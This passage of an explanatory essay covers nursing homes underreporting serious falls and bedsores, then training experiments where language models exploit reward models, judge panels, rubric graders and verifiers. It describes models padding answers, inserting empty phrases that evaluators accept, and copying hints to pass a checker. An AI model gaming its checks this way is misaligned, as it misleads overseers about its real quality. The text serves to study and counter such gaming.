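Some of the 15 quality measures can easily be checked against hospital bills. When a resident breaks a hip in a fall and goes to hospital, the home must record the fall, and the hospital bills the insurer. In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, Sanghavi and Chen (2023) matched hospital bills to assessments at 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. The homes had reported only 60.0 per cent of long-stay residents' serious falls and 67.7 per cent of their severe pressure ulcers (deep bedsores).

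Nursing homes that reported a smaller share of their serious falls received higher quality ratings. The table compares the average star ratings of homes that reported fewer than half of their serious falls with those of homes that reported more than 80 per cent.

| Rating | Reported under half | Reported over 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Quality measures | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Staffing | 2.98 | 3.21 |
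| Overall | 3.08 | 3.22 |

Homes that left out the most falls looked better in their own reports but had worse inspection ratings. Their overall ratings were also slightly lower, so combining several kinds of information gave some protection against underreporting. That protection failed for pressure ulcers, where homes that reported fewer had slightly better quality, inspection and overall ratings. Inspectors visit about once a year and check only a sample of residents' assessments, so they can easily miss an unrecorded pressure ulcer.

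Nursing homes that hid falls didn't necessarily hide pressure ulcers, or the reverse. States whose homes reported more falls tended to report fewer pressure ulcers. Sanghavi and Chen think this is partly because homes report problems more accurately when they see them more often, and falls and ulcers are common in different homes. A second self-reported measure was therefore a poor guide to whether the first was reported honestly.

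### Falls missing from the records

Federal inspectors have since repeated the comparison on newer data. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), used hospital bills to identify 42,236 falls that put nursing home residents in hospital with a major injury in the year to June 2023. The homes had failed to report 18,369 of these falls.

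Nursing homes that published fall rates of 2 per cent or less had left out almost two-thirds of their serious falls, while those that published rates of 5 per cent or more had left out about a third. Suppose two homes each have 100 residents, six of whom have a serious fall. If one home reports four of the falls and the other reports two, the second looks twice as safe, and a family that picks it for its lower rate may be choosing the home with worse records.

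HHS OIG describes a large nursing home in New York that had 13 such falls and reported only three of them. Its published fall rate was 1.3 per cent, well below the national average of 3.4 per cent, and it had a five-star rating.

It is less clear whether homes leave out falls to get more stars. HHS OIG didn't investigate their reasons, and any home with careless records will have a low published fall rate, whether or not it means to. Reporting also differed little by overall rating, with five-star homes failing to report 45 per cent of falls and one-star homes 43 per cent. Falls are just one of 15 quality measures, so hiding them can improve a home's grade only to a limited extent.

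The difference between short-stay and long-stay residents also suggests that carelessness plays a large part. Homes failed to report 54 per cent of short-stay residents' falls, but only 27 per cent of long-stay residents' falls. The star rating uses the fall rate for long-stay residents, so if homes were hiding falls mainly to protect their stars, they would probably have hidden a larger share of those residents' falls. Homes may report more of them because staff know long-stay residents better and are more likely to hear what happened to them in hospital.

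For-profit nursing homes failed to report 45 per cent of falls, non-profit homes 39 per cent and government-owned homes 33 per cent, which would fit a financial motive. Whatever the reason, a home gains nothing from correcting the omission. HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) cites an earlier investigation which found that home health agencies had failed to report 55 per cent of comparable falls, so the problem isn't confined to nursing homes.

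The 40 per cent that Sanghavi and Chen found covers only long-stay residents, so the closer comparison is with the newer figure for that group, 27 per cent, rather than with the 43 per cent. Reporting may therefore have improved over the decade, though the two studies chose their cases differently.

### More measures or more sources of data

Adding a measure and adding an independent source of data solve different problems. The English eye clinic neglected follow-up appointments because no target covered them. A target for follow-ups might have prevented the harm, even if the hospital had supplied the figures itself. The ambulance trusts that altered their logs already had several targets, and their figures needed checking against records kept by someone else.

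Independent data can't make up for missing measures either. When CMS published results for only some measures, those results came from inspectors, but quality still fell on the unpublished measures.

A source is independent enough for this purpose if the people being rated can't easily change it and those who produce it have no reason to help them. Hospital bills nearly meet this standard, because the hospital writes them to get paid and gains nothing by hiding a nursing home resident's fall, though it may forget to record how an injury happened. Payroll data are a compromise. They still come from the nursing home, but reporting a nurse who doesn't exist is harder when the home must also falsify her wages.

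Inspections are independent in principle, and Bevan and Hood note that nursing home inspectors in the US and Australia rarely finish a visit without a useful tip from staff. But this depends on inspectors visiting. *Nursing Home Inspect* (Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein, 2017), a database that the news organisation ProPublica keeps up to date, shows that by June 2026, 84 per cent of homes in Alabama and 57 per cent in Virginia had gone at least two years without a standard inspection.

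It also matters whether an agency compares the second source with the first. CMS already had a record of the falls because it runs Medicare, the insurance programme that paid for these hospital stays, but it was researchers and the watchdog who compared the two sets of records. Combining inspections and self-reports in one star rating is no substitute for this comparison, since a composite score hides any discrepancy between them.

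CMS has decided to build the comparison into the fall measure itself. RTI International's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025) sets out the new calculation, which counts a resident as having had a serious fall if any of three things is true:

1. The home reported a fall with a major injury.
2. The home reported a fall, and a hospital's records show a major injury that probably resulted from it.
3. A hospital's records show both a fall and a major injury, whatever the home reported.

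The third rule does the most to prevent false reporting. According to HHS OIG, the experts who advised CMS were evenly split on whether to include it or use only the first two. Without the third rule, a home would no longer benefit from playing down an injury, but it would still benefit from leaving out the fall altogether.

The new measure isn't part of the star rating yet. LeadingAge Minnesota's *The Future of the Falls with Major Injury Quality Measure* (2026), a March notice to nursing homes, says that some other CMS programmes have begun to use the new method. CMS has also started to audit samples of homes' medical records. HHS OIG recommended making fall reports accurate and looking for similar fixes to other measures. It still lists both recommendations as not carried out and expects an update in January 2027.

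Even with the third rule, the measure will miss falls that don't lead to hospital treatment, unless the home reports them. A home could therefore keep its score down by delaying sending an injured resident to hospital, or by not sending them at all, which would be worse for residents than false paperwork. Neither the homes' reports nor the hospitals' bills would show this, but an inspector or a relative might notice.

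## Training experiments with several reward models or judges

AI researchers can test the effect of using several measures more directly than a health department can, because a health department can't rerun a year with fewer measures. Researchers can train the same language model once with a single reward model and once with an ensemble, then compare the results on a score that training did not optimize. They can also follow a training run to see when the responses start to get worse while the reward keeps rising.

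The ensembles here consist of reward models or AI judges that are all meant to score the same thing, such as how helpful a response is.

### Five reward models trained on the same examples

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. A much larger reward model, used in place of human judgement, picked the better response in each training example and later scored the results. In some runs, the researchers reversed a random quarter of its choices because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

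They combined the five scores in three ways:

- Averaging takes the mean.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score.
- Disagreement-penalised scoring takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the scores.

In one test, the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 responses. When a quarter of the training choices were wrong, choosing from more responses eventually led to worse picks under a typical single reward model or the average of five. The other two rules showed no such decline. All three rules beat a typical single model on the larger model's score, by up to about 30 per cent when the training choices were intact and up to about 75 per cent when a quarter were wrong.

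Percentages of such a score are hard to interpret because its zero point is arbitrary. In the runs with wrong choices, the ensembles' picks beat a single model's on about 58 per cent of requests, and on over 70 per cent with the largest reward models.

In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, worst-case scoring and the disagreement penalty reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it by themselves. The decline disappeared when the researchers added a small penalty (a weight of 0.01) for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the final responses. Coste and colleagues also extended some runs from 3,000 training steps to 10,000, and the ensembles' results held up throughout.

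That is a success, but the conditions were favourable because the wrong choices were random and so didn't favour any particular style of response. Human raters' mistakes may favour one style, such as long answers, and five reward models trained on their choices could all learn the same bias.

### What each way of combining scores can stop

The table shows how the rules differ in a made-up example where five reward models score four responses to one request. The disagreement penalty is half the variance. The table also includes the median, which researchers tried in later experiments.

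| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Median | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weaker answer that one model overrates | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 10 | 4.4 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Very good answer that one model underrates | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 7 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

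Between the first two responses, averaging picks the weaker one because of a single overly high score. The other rules pick the better one. But worst-case scoring and the disagreement penalty pick the sound answer over the very good one, because one score for the very good answer is too low.

Every rule picks the bad answer that all five models overrate. Worst-case scoring helps only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response, and a disagreement penalty helps only if the models disagree about it. Both of these cautious rules can even make the problem worse. The bad answer leads the very good one by 2.2 points under averaging, but by 5.1 with the disagreement penalty and by 7 under worst-case scoring. The larger lead would give a language model in training a stronger incentive to produce the bad answer.

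In Coste and colleagues' runs, the disagreement penalty worked as intended against errors the reward models didn't share. In the runs with wrong choices, the variance between the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the language model was trained on the mean, but rose by only about 20 per cent with the penalty. Training on the mean had evidently led to responses that some reward models overrated and others didn't.

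Worst-case scoring also needs scores on a common scale. Reward models usually learn by comparing two responses to the same request, so adding 10 points to both scores would not change their training. If one model happens to score everything lower than the other four, those four have no effect on the worst-case score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by training each model to keep the sum of its two scores in each pair close to zero.

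### Reward models that differ from the beginning

Developers usually pretrain a reward model on a large body of text, from which it learns general patterns, and then fine-tune it on examples of people's preferences. Coste and colleagues' five models shared their pretraining, which suggests that models pretrained separately would work better.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each of them five times to get 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test examples, but they often disagreed about which of many responses was best. On a summarising task, pairs of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 16 about 57 per cent of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 40 per cent if they didn't.

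Varying the reward models' pretraining helped. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, the one chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining was better than the starting model's usual output 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model.

The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. The table shows how a larger reward model scored the trained chatbots' helpfulness. Both ensembles use the mean score. A weaker penalty lets the chatbot move further from its starting point.

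| Weight of penalty for moving away | Single reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality was already falling when the penalty weight dropped to 0.05. With the ensemble of differently pretrained models, quality was still improving at 0.05 and fell much less at 0.025. The ensemble therefore delayed and reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. With the largest reward models, quality was still rising under both averaged ensembles at the weakest penalty tested, 0.01, but had started to slip under a single model.

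More cautious rules for combining scores did not consistently improve results. In the bottom row of the table, subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores raised the result for the ensemble with shared pretraining from 0.04 to 0.24, but lowered the other ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. In the summary test, worst-case scoring reached 88.3 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the mean.

The larger reward model used to score these results was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with a separate language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences. Ensembles were still better by its ratings, but the ratings also showed more cases where further training made responses worse.

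### Flaws that all the reward models rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the responses had changed. Even when training used the average of five reward models with different pretraining, several flaws grew:

- About half of the chatbot's answers became lists. In the human preference data, lists made up roughly 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post also doubled.
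- Summaries of news articles, which the reward models scored for factual accuracy, became much shorter and left out more numbers.

A summary that says very little contains few errors, so the last change is an easy way to score well on accuracy. The longer summaries had some basis in the data, where the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than those they rejected, but training greatly exaggerated this preference.

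Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the reward models scored these flaws as improvements. Their explanation is that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline responses that resemble the training data, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong way to unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning moves a language model towards unfamiliar responses.

The evidence on lists is a little less complete. With three of the five reward models, each used alone, about half of the answers were lists. If the other two rewarded lists less, worst-case scoring might have limited lists somewhat, but the researchers tracked these flaws only for the mean.

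### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models takes about five times the computing resources of running one, so later researchers looked for versions that needed fewer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single reward model with three separate output layers. This model prevented much of the decline that a standard reward model showed over 15 passes of training.

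In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of a model into eight "experts", trained them on human preferences, and then merged them into a single reward model by weighted average. The merged model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary reward model. In a test with a language model of 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), quality under a single standard reward model rose early and then collapsed. The better merged versions generally did better than ensembles of four separate reward models, whether the ensembles used the mean, worst-case scoring or a disagreement penalty.

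Quality under the merged reward model still declined after its peak, but it ended well above the level reached with the standard one. The larger model used to measure quality had again been trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so the actual decline may have been larger than measured.

### A panel of four evaluators

The clearest recent test used grade-school mathematics, where a computer can check the answers without a larger reward model. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026). An evaluator was asked a general question about each solution, "Is the answer correct?", without seeing the correct answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

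When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost as fast as in training with the correct answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with repeated answers and empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from a panel of four evaluators, made up of the model in training and three fixed models from other developers (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). The reward curve was smoother, but the result was the same. Accuracy improved, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising, because the model had found empty patterns of argument that most of the evaluators accepted.

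This failure is more informative because the reward averaged logarithms, which already penalized a solution heavily if even one evaluator firmly rejected it. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the average reward is about −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 the solution would earn if all four put it at 0.5. The reward could therefore rise as it did only if firm rejections became rare.

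The panel could have been more varied. One member was SmolLM3, the model being trained, and accuracy had also peaked and then declined in an earlier test with SmolLM3 as the only evaluator. A panel of larger or more carefully chosen evaluators might have delayed the decline. Even so, models from four developers accepted much the same bad arguments, which raises the question of how often different language models make the same mistakes.

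### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random picking.

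Some overlap in wrong answers is to be expected, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest, and an error in the answer key would cause good models to be marked wrong on the same question. But the overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce their errors while making the remaining errors more alike.

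Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82 per cent of the questions. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, they are 9 percentage points above that level, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

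Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41 per cent against 51). A judge that resembles the model being trained may therefore be especially poor at catching its errors.

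Kohli found that nine AI judges from seven families of models were worth about two independent votes. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 0.02 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

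People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the judges' shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But even on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges.

The panel's majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, while the judges averaged about 67.5 per cent individually. But the best judge alone scored 71.8 per cent on this test and beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on three others. Finding the best judge requires some correct answers, though, and a developer without them can use a panel instead of guessing.

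Kohli's attempts to get more out of the panel mostly failed:

- Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.
- Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.
- Established methods of weighting the votes made up at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, apart from one unstable method that did better on one test and worse than a plain vote on another.

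Panels of people seemed about twice as independent, but Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from the pooled human answers, without tracking who gave each one. So the estimate can't show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

### Panels that choose between responses

These measurements come from fixed questions, where nobody was searching for responses that the judges overrate. In audits by Afrin and Shihab, real reward models chose the best of 32 responses. Four reward models from three families counted as only about 1.5 independent ones. With a single reward model, the chosen response's score overstated its quality by 1.19 for one small language model and 1.27 for another. With the panel of four, the overstatement fell to 0.80 and 0.69, respectively.

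The responses improved less. The quality lost by not choosing the best response fell from 1.80 to 1.62 for one language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the other. A panel may thus make scores much more accurate without making the choices much better. These figures are only suggestive, because Afrin and Shihab used another reward model to judge quality. They also tested only one panel of four, so its particular members could explain the difference.

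Their second audit avoided both problems. They used school mathematics questions with known answers and tested all 31 panels that could be formed from five reward models. On average, the full panel of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model.

How the scores were combined made hardly any difference. On 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 responses was correct. The mean of all five scores picked a correct response on 12 problems. Worst-case scoring, a disagreement penalty and weights based on how the errors overlapped each picked one on 13, the CARE method on 11 and the best single reward model on 9. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but every method missed the correct responses on at least 31 of the 44 problems.

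Outside judges can be a poor substitute for known answers. Afrin and Shihab compared how two reward models from outside the panels ranked the same responses. The rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where the models tended to favour opposite responses. A developer who audits a panel on open-ended requests could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which outside judge they use.

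### Adding a few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts had more success supplying known answers than adding evaluators. They went back to using the model in training as the only evaluator, and included the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when they supplied answers for 10 per cent of problems, and slipped only slightly when they supplied answers for 1 per cent.

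They think the known answers keep the evaluator's judgments tied to actual correctness. The logarithm may also help, because it means rare checks against known answers can offset many small gains from gaming. An empty phrase that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator has the right answer and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the reward falls by 6.8, about 70 times as much.

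The method requires problems that have definite answers and resemble the rest of the training. Stopping early also avoids the collapse, but a developer still has to check accuracy to know when to stop. Both approaches would have been harder to apply to Eisenstein and colleagues' chatbot, because there is no answer key for how many of its replies should have been lists.

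## Training experiments with rewards made of several criteria

Rewards for language models now often combine measures of different qualities, such as accuracy, format and length, much as a balanced scorecard does. For example, if every judge of helpfulness overrates long answers and lists, a developer can score brevity separately.

### Targets instead of fixed weights

In an early study of this kind, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One part of the reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used the average of several other automatic measures of text quality.

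When the researchers trained on either part alone, the quality of replies rose until that part's score reached a turning point, then fell. They then fitted a surface showing quality for each combination of the two scores. Its highest point didn't match the two separate turning points, and they attribute the difference to correlation between the parts. The highest point was only a prediction, since no run had reached it. But using it to set training targets produced better replies than using the separate turning points.

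Their remedy replaces fixed weights with a target for each part. Training keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while bringing each score rᵢ to its target θᵢ. In effect, it maximises

closeness to the starting model + Σ μᵢ(rᵢ − θᵢ)

where μᵢ is the current weight on part i. The weight rises while the score is below its target and falls once the score is above it. In the most successful version, the weight could become negative, so that overshooting a target lowered the reward. Kaplan and Norton's minimum levels only rule out scores that are too low, but these targets also guard against scores that are too high to trust.

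Two versions with targets produced better replies than fixed weights. The researchers had used ten runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the targets. The best version was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent too high or too low made the replies worse, so the method needs a fairly accurate outside measure of quality to begin with. It is unclear how well the method would work with larger models or with rewards that have more than two parts.

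### Graders that misapply a rubric

Rubrics usually have far more than two parts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined a sample of 500 prompts whose rubrics had about 26 criteria each. A grader, itself a language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

reward = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

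where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and gᵢ is 1 if the grader thinks the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

A model can earn a high reward for a poor answer if the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something that matters. To tell these problems apart, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in training. They looked for grading errors by comparing the panel's marks with the grader's on the same rubric, and for omissions by comparing the panel's preferences with and without the rubric.

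They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small Alibaba model, separately on medical and science questions. In each field, they ran the training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak grader matched the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The stronger grader matched it on 92 per cent of criteria in both fields.

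With the weak grader, the reward kept rising long after the answers had stopped improving. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training, then slipped to 0.36. All three panel members also rejected a growing share of the criteria for which the weak grader had just begun to give credit. On medical questions, that share rose from 39 per cent at first to 65 per cent by the end. In science, it rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

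The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit for a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them, treated something the answer only implied as if it had been stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of the three kinds was nearly the same, so combining the two graders might leave many of these mistakes in place.

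Some of the strong grader's apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. In a separate test, it matched the marks of medical and science experts about as well as the individual panel members did.

### Better marks for worse answers

The strong grader didn't solve the second problem. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4 per cent. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

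| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and only 8.6 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was on safety warnings, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Answers became nearly three times as long.

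Padding an answer can raise its reward even when it adds a false claim. In a made-up rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, nine are for facts to include and one is for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer that covers four of the facts scores 5/10. Three more paragraphs might add two of the missing facts and one false claim, for a score of 6/10. If the criterion against false claims had three times the weight of each of the others, the short answer would score 7/12 and the long one 6/12. Adding more facts to the rubric would reward padding even more. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting criteria and adding penalties, but they haven't tested either.

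The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more claims and more incorrect ones, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The lower rating for factual correctness may partly reflect length, because judges were instructed to rate answers by the number of false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Judges with different instructions might have rated the long answers higher.

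The same trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. The smaller fall may have to do with length, because the answers grew by only about two-thirds on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, but that can't explain the difference, because the model hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't use them for these ratings.

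One judge rated the trained models' answers lower in overall quality than the starting model's in all four runs, but the fall was smaller with the strong grader. In medicine, ratings fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### What audits add

Developers cannot, in general, detect such problems from the training record alone, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They consider a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each response, and assume that it never rejects a correct one. The verifier would give the same rewards whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong. Training would therefore produce the same record, including all the changes inside the model, so no method that uses only this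 record can tell the two cases apart.

The proof doesn't depend on the verifier's acceptance rule, so it also applies when a response must meet 20 criteria to be accepted. The proof is similar to Afrin and Shihab's, which shows that a panel's scores can't distinguish real quality from a bias all the judges share.

Moya and colleagues also tested a remedy on a small language model that had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

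The remedy was to audit accepted answers and use the results to adjust each training step. If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, p_G the share that are correct and p_H the share that are accepted but wrong, then

p = p_G + p_H

The researchers calculated which change to the model would make the audited errors less likely, then removed any part of that change that would affect p. The remaining change can reduce p_H only by raising p_G by the same amount. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2 per cent of answers were correct, and 95.2 per cent were still correct when they audited only a random quarter of accepted answers.

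Auditing a quarter was probably enough because the errors were so alike. Any audited sample would contain many copied hints, and making those less likely also makes copying less likely elsewhere. The audits were also always correct, which is hard to achieve when auditing medical advice.

Some warning signs may still work in practice without audits. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model answer questions with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, the likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the reward was still climbing.

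This doesn't contradict the proof, which rules out only a method that works whatever the correct answers are. The warning sign depends on the model already being able to satisfy the rubric. Even before training, the medical model scored 0.75 when shown the rubric and 0.25 without it. But the method can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

### Why two equal fixes had different effects

Once an audit has found errors, the developer must decide which to fix first. Counting them can be misleading. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows this with a tiny model that learned to multiply single digits. For each of the 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right answer and two wrong ones. One wrong answer was the same for every problem, and the other varied.

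The researchers compared two fixes to the verifier that removed the same number of errors. One stopped it from accepting a wrong answer that all the problems shared, and the other stopped it from accepting wrong answers that varied between problems. With the training step size a developer would have chosen based on the reward, the model's true accuracy was 98.7 per cent after the first fix and 90.9 per cent after the second. With steps three times as large, the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 38. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching it would have had no reason to worry.

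This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose it answers 47 to 7 × 8 and the verifier accepts it. The update also makes 47 more likely as an answer to other problems. If the verifier accepts 47 on those problems too, their updates reinforce it. If it rejects 47, their updates make that answer less likely, and the effect is stronger the more often the model gives it. Updates from the other 63 problems may therefore counteract an error that the verifier accepts on only one.

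Li and colleagues tested this by giving each problem its own copy of the model. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. But sharing parameters across problems explains only part of the gap between the two fixes. A version with separate parameters for each problem still had a 6-point gap, because the starting model was more likely to give one kind of wrong answer than the other. If the two effects add up, sharing accounts for about 32 of the 38 points at the larger step size but only 2 of the 8 at the ordinary step size, and those 2 points could be due to chance.

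A stock safety warning that earns credit on hundreds of medical questions might be the rubric counterpart of a shared wrong answer. Fixing how the grader treats that warning could help more than correcting hundreds of unrelated mistakes. This extrapolates from a multiplication model that had only about 100,000 parameters and whose errors the researchers had planted in earlier training.

### Weighting the parts of a reward

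Even if every part of a reward is accurate, the weights may not have the effect the developer intends. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response counts according to how it compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With several rewards, developers usually add them up first and then apply this formula. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide differences between responses. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first response fails both. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second response passes one or both. The paper's method applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response passes both.

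In a test with mathematics problems, models received one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The length limit was much easier to satisfy. With both methods, one of the models earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell at first. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how many answers were too long. This resembles the behavior of the distributor's branch manager, who worked on whichever grades were easy to influence.

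Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The original rule gave a short wrong answer 1 point, the same as a long correct one, but the new rule gave short wrong answers 0 points. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Answers that earn the length reward | Normalisation | Correct | Too long |
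|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short answer | Rewards together | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short answer | Each reward separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only correct short answers | Rewards together | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only correct short answers | Each reward separately | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Changing the rule raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points but also led to more long answers. The weights also had a more predictable effect after the change. The new rule makes correctness work much like a minimum that a manager must reach before anything else counts.

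Normalising each reward separately has a drawback when the rewards overlap. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that whatever correlated rewards have in common counts once for each of them. They tried to remove the double counting with a correction based on the correlations. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, the correction gives the second reward a negative weight if the correlation exceeds

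2ab / (a² + b²)

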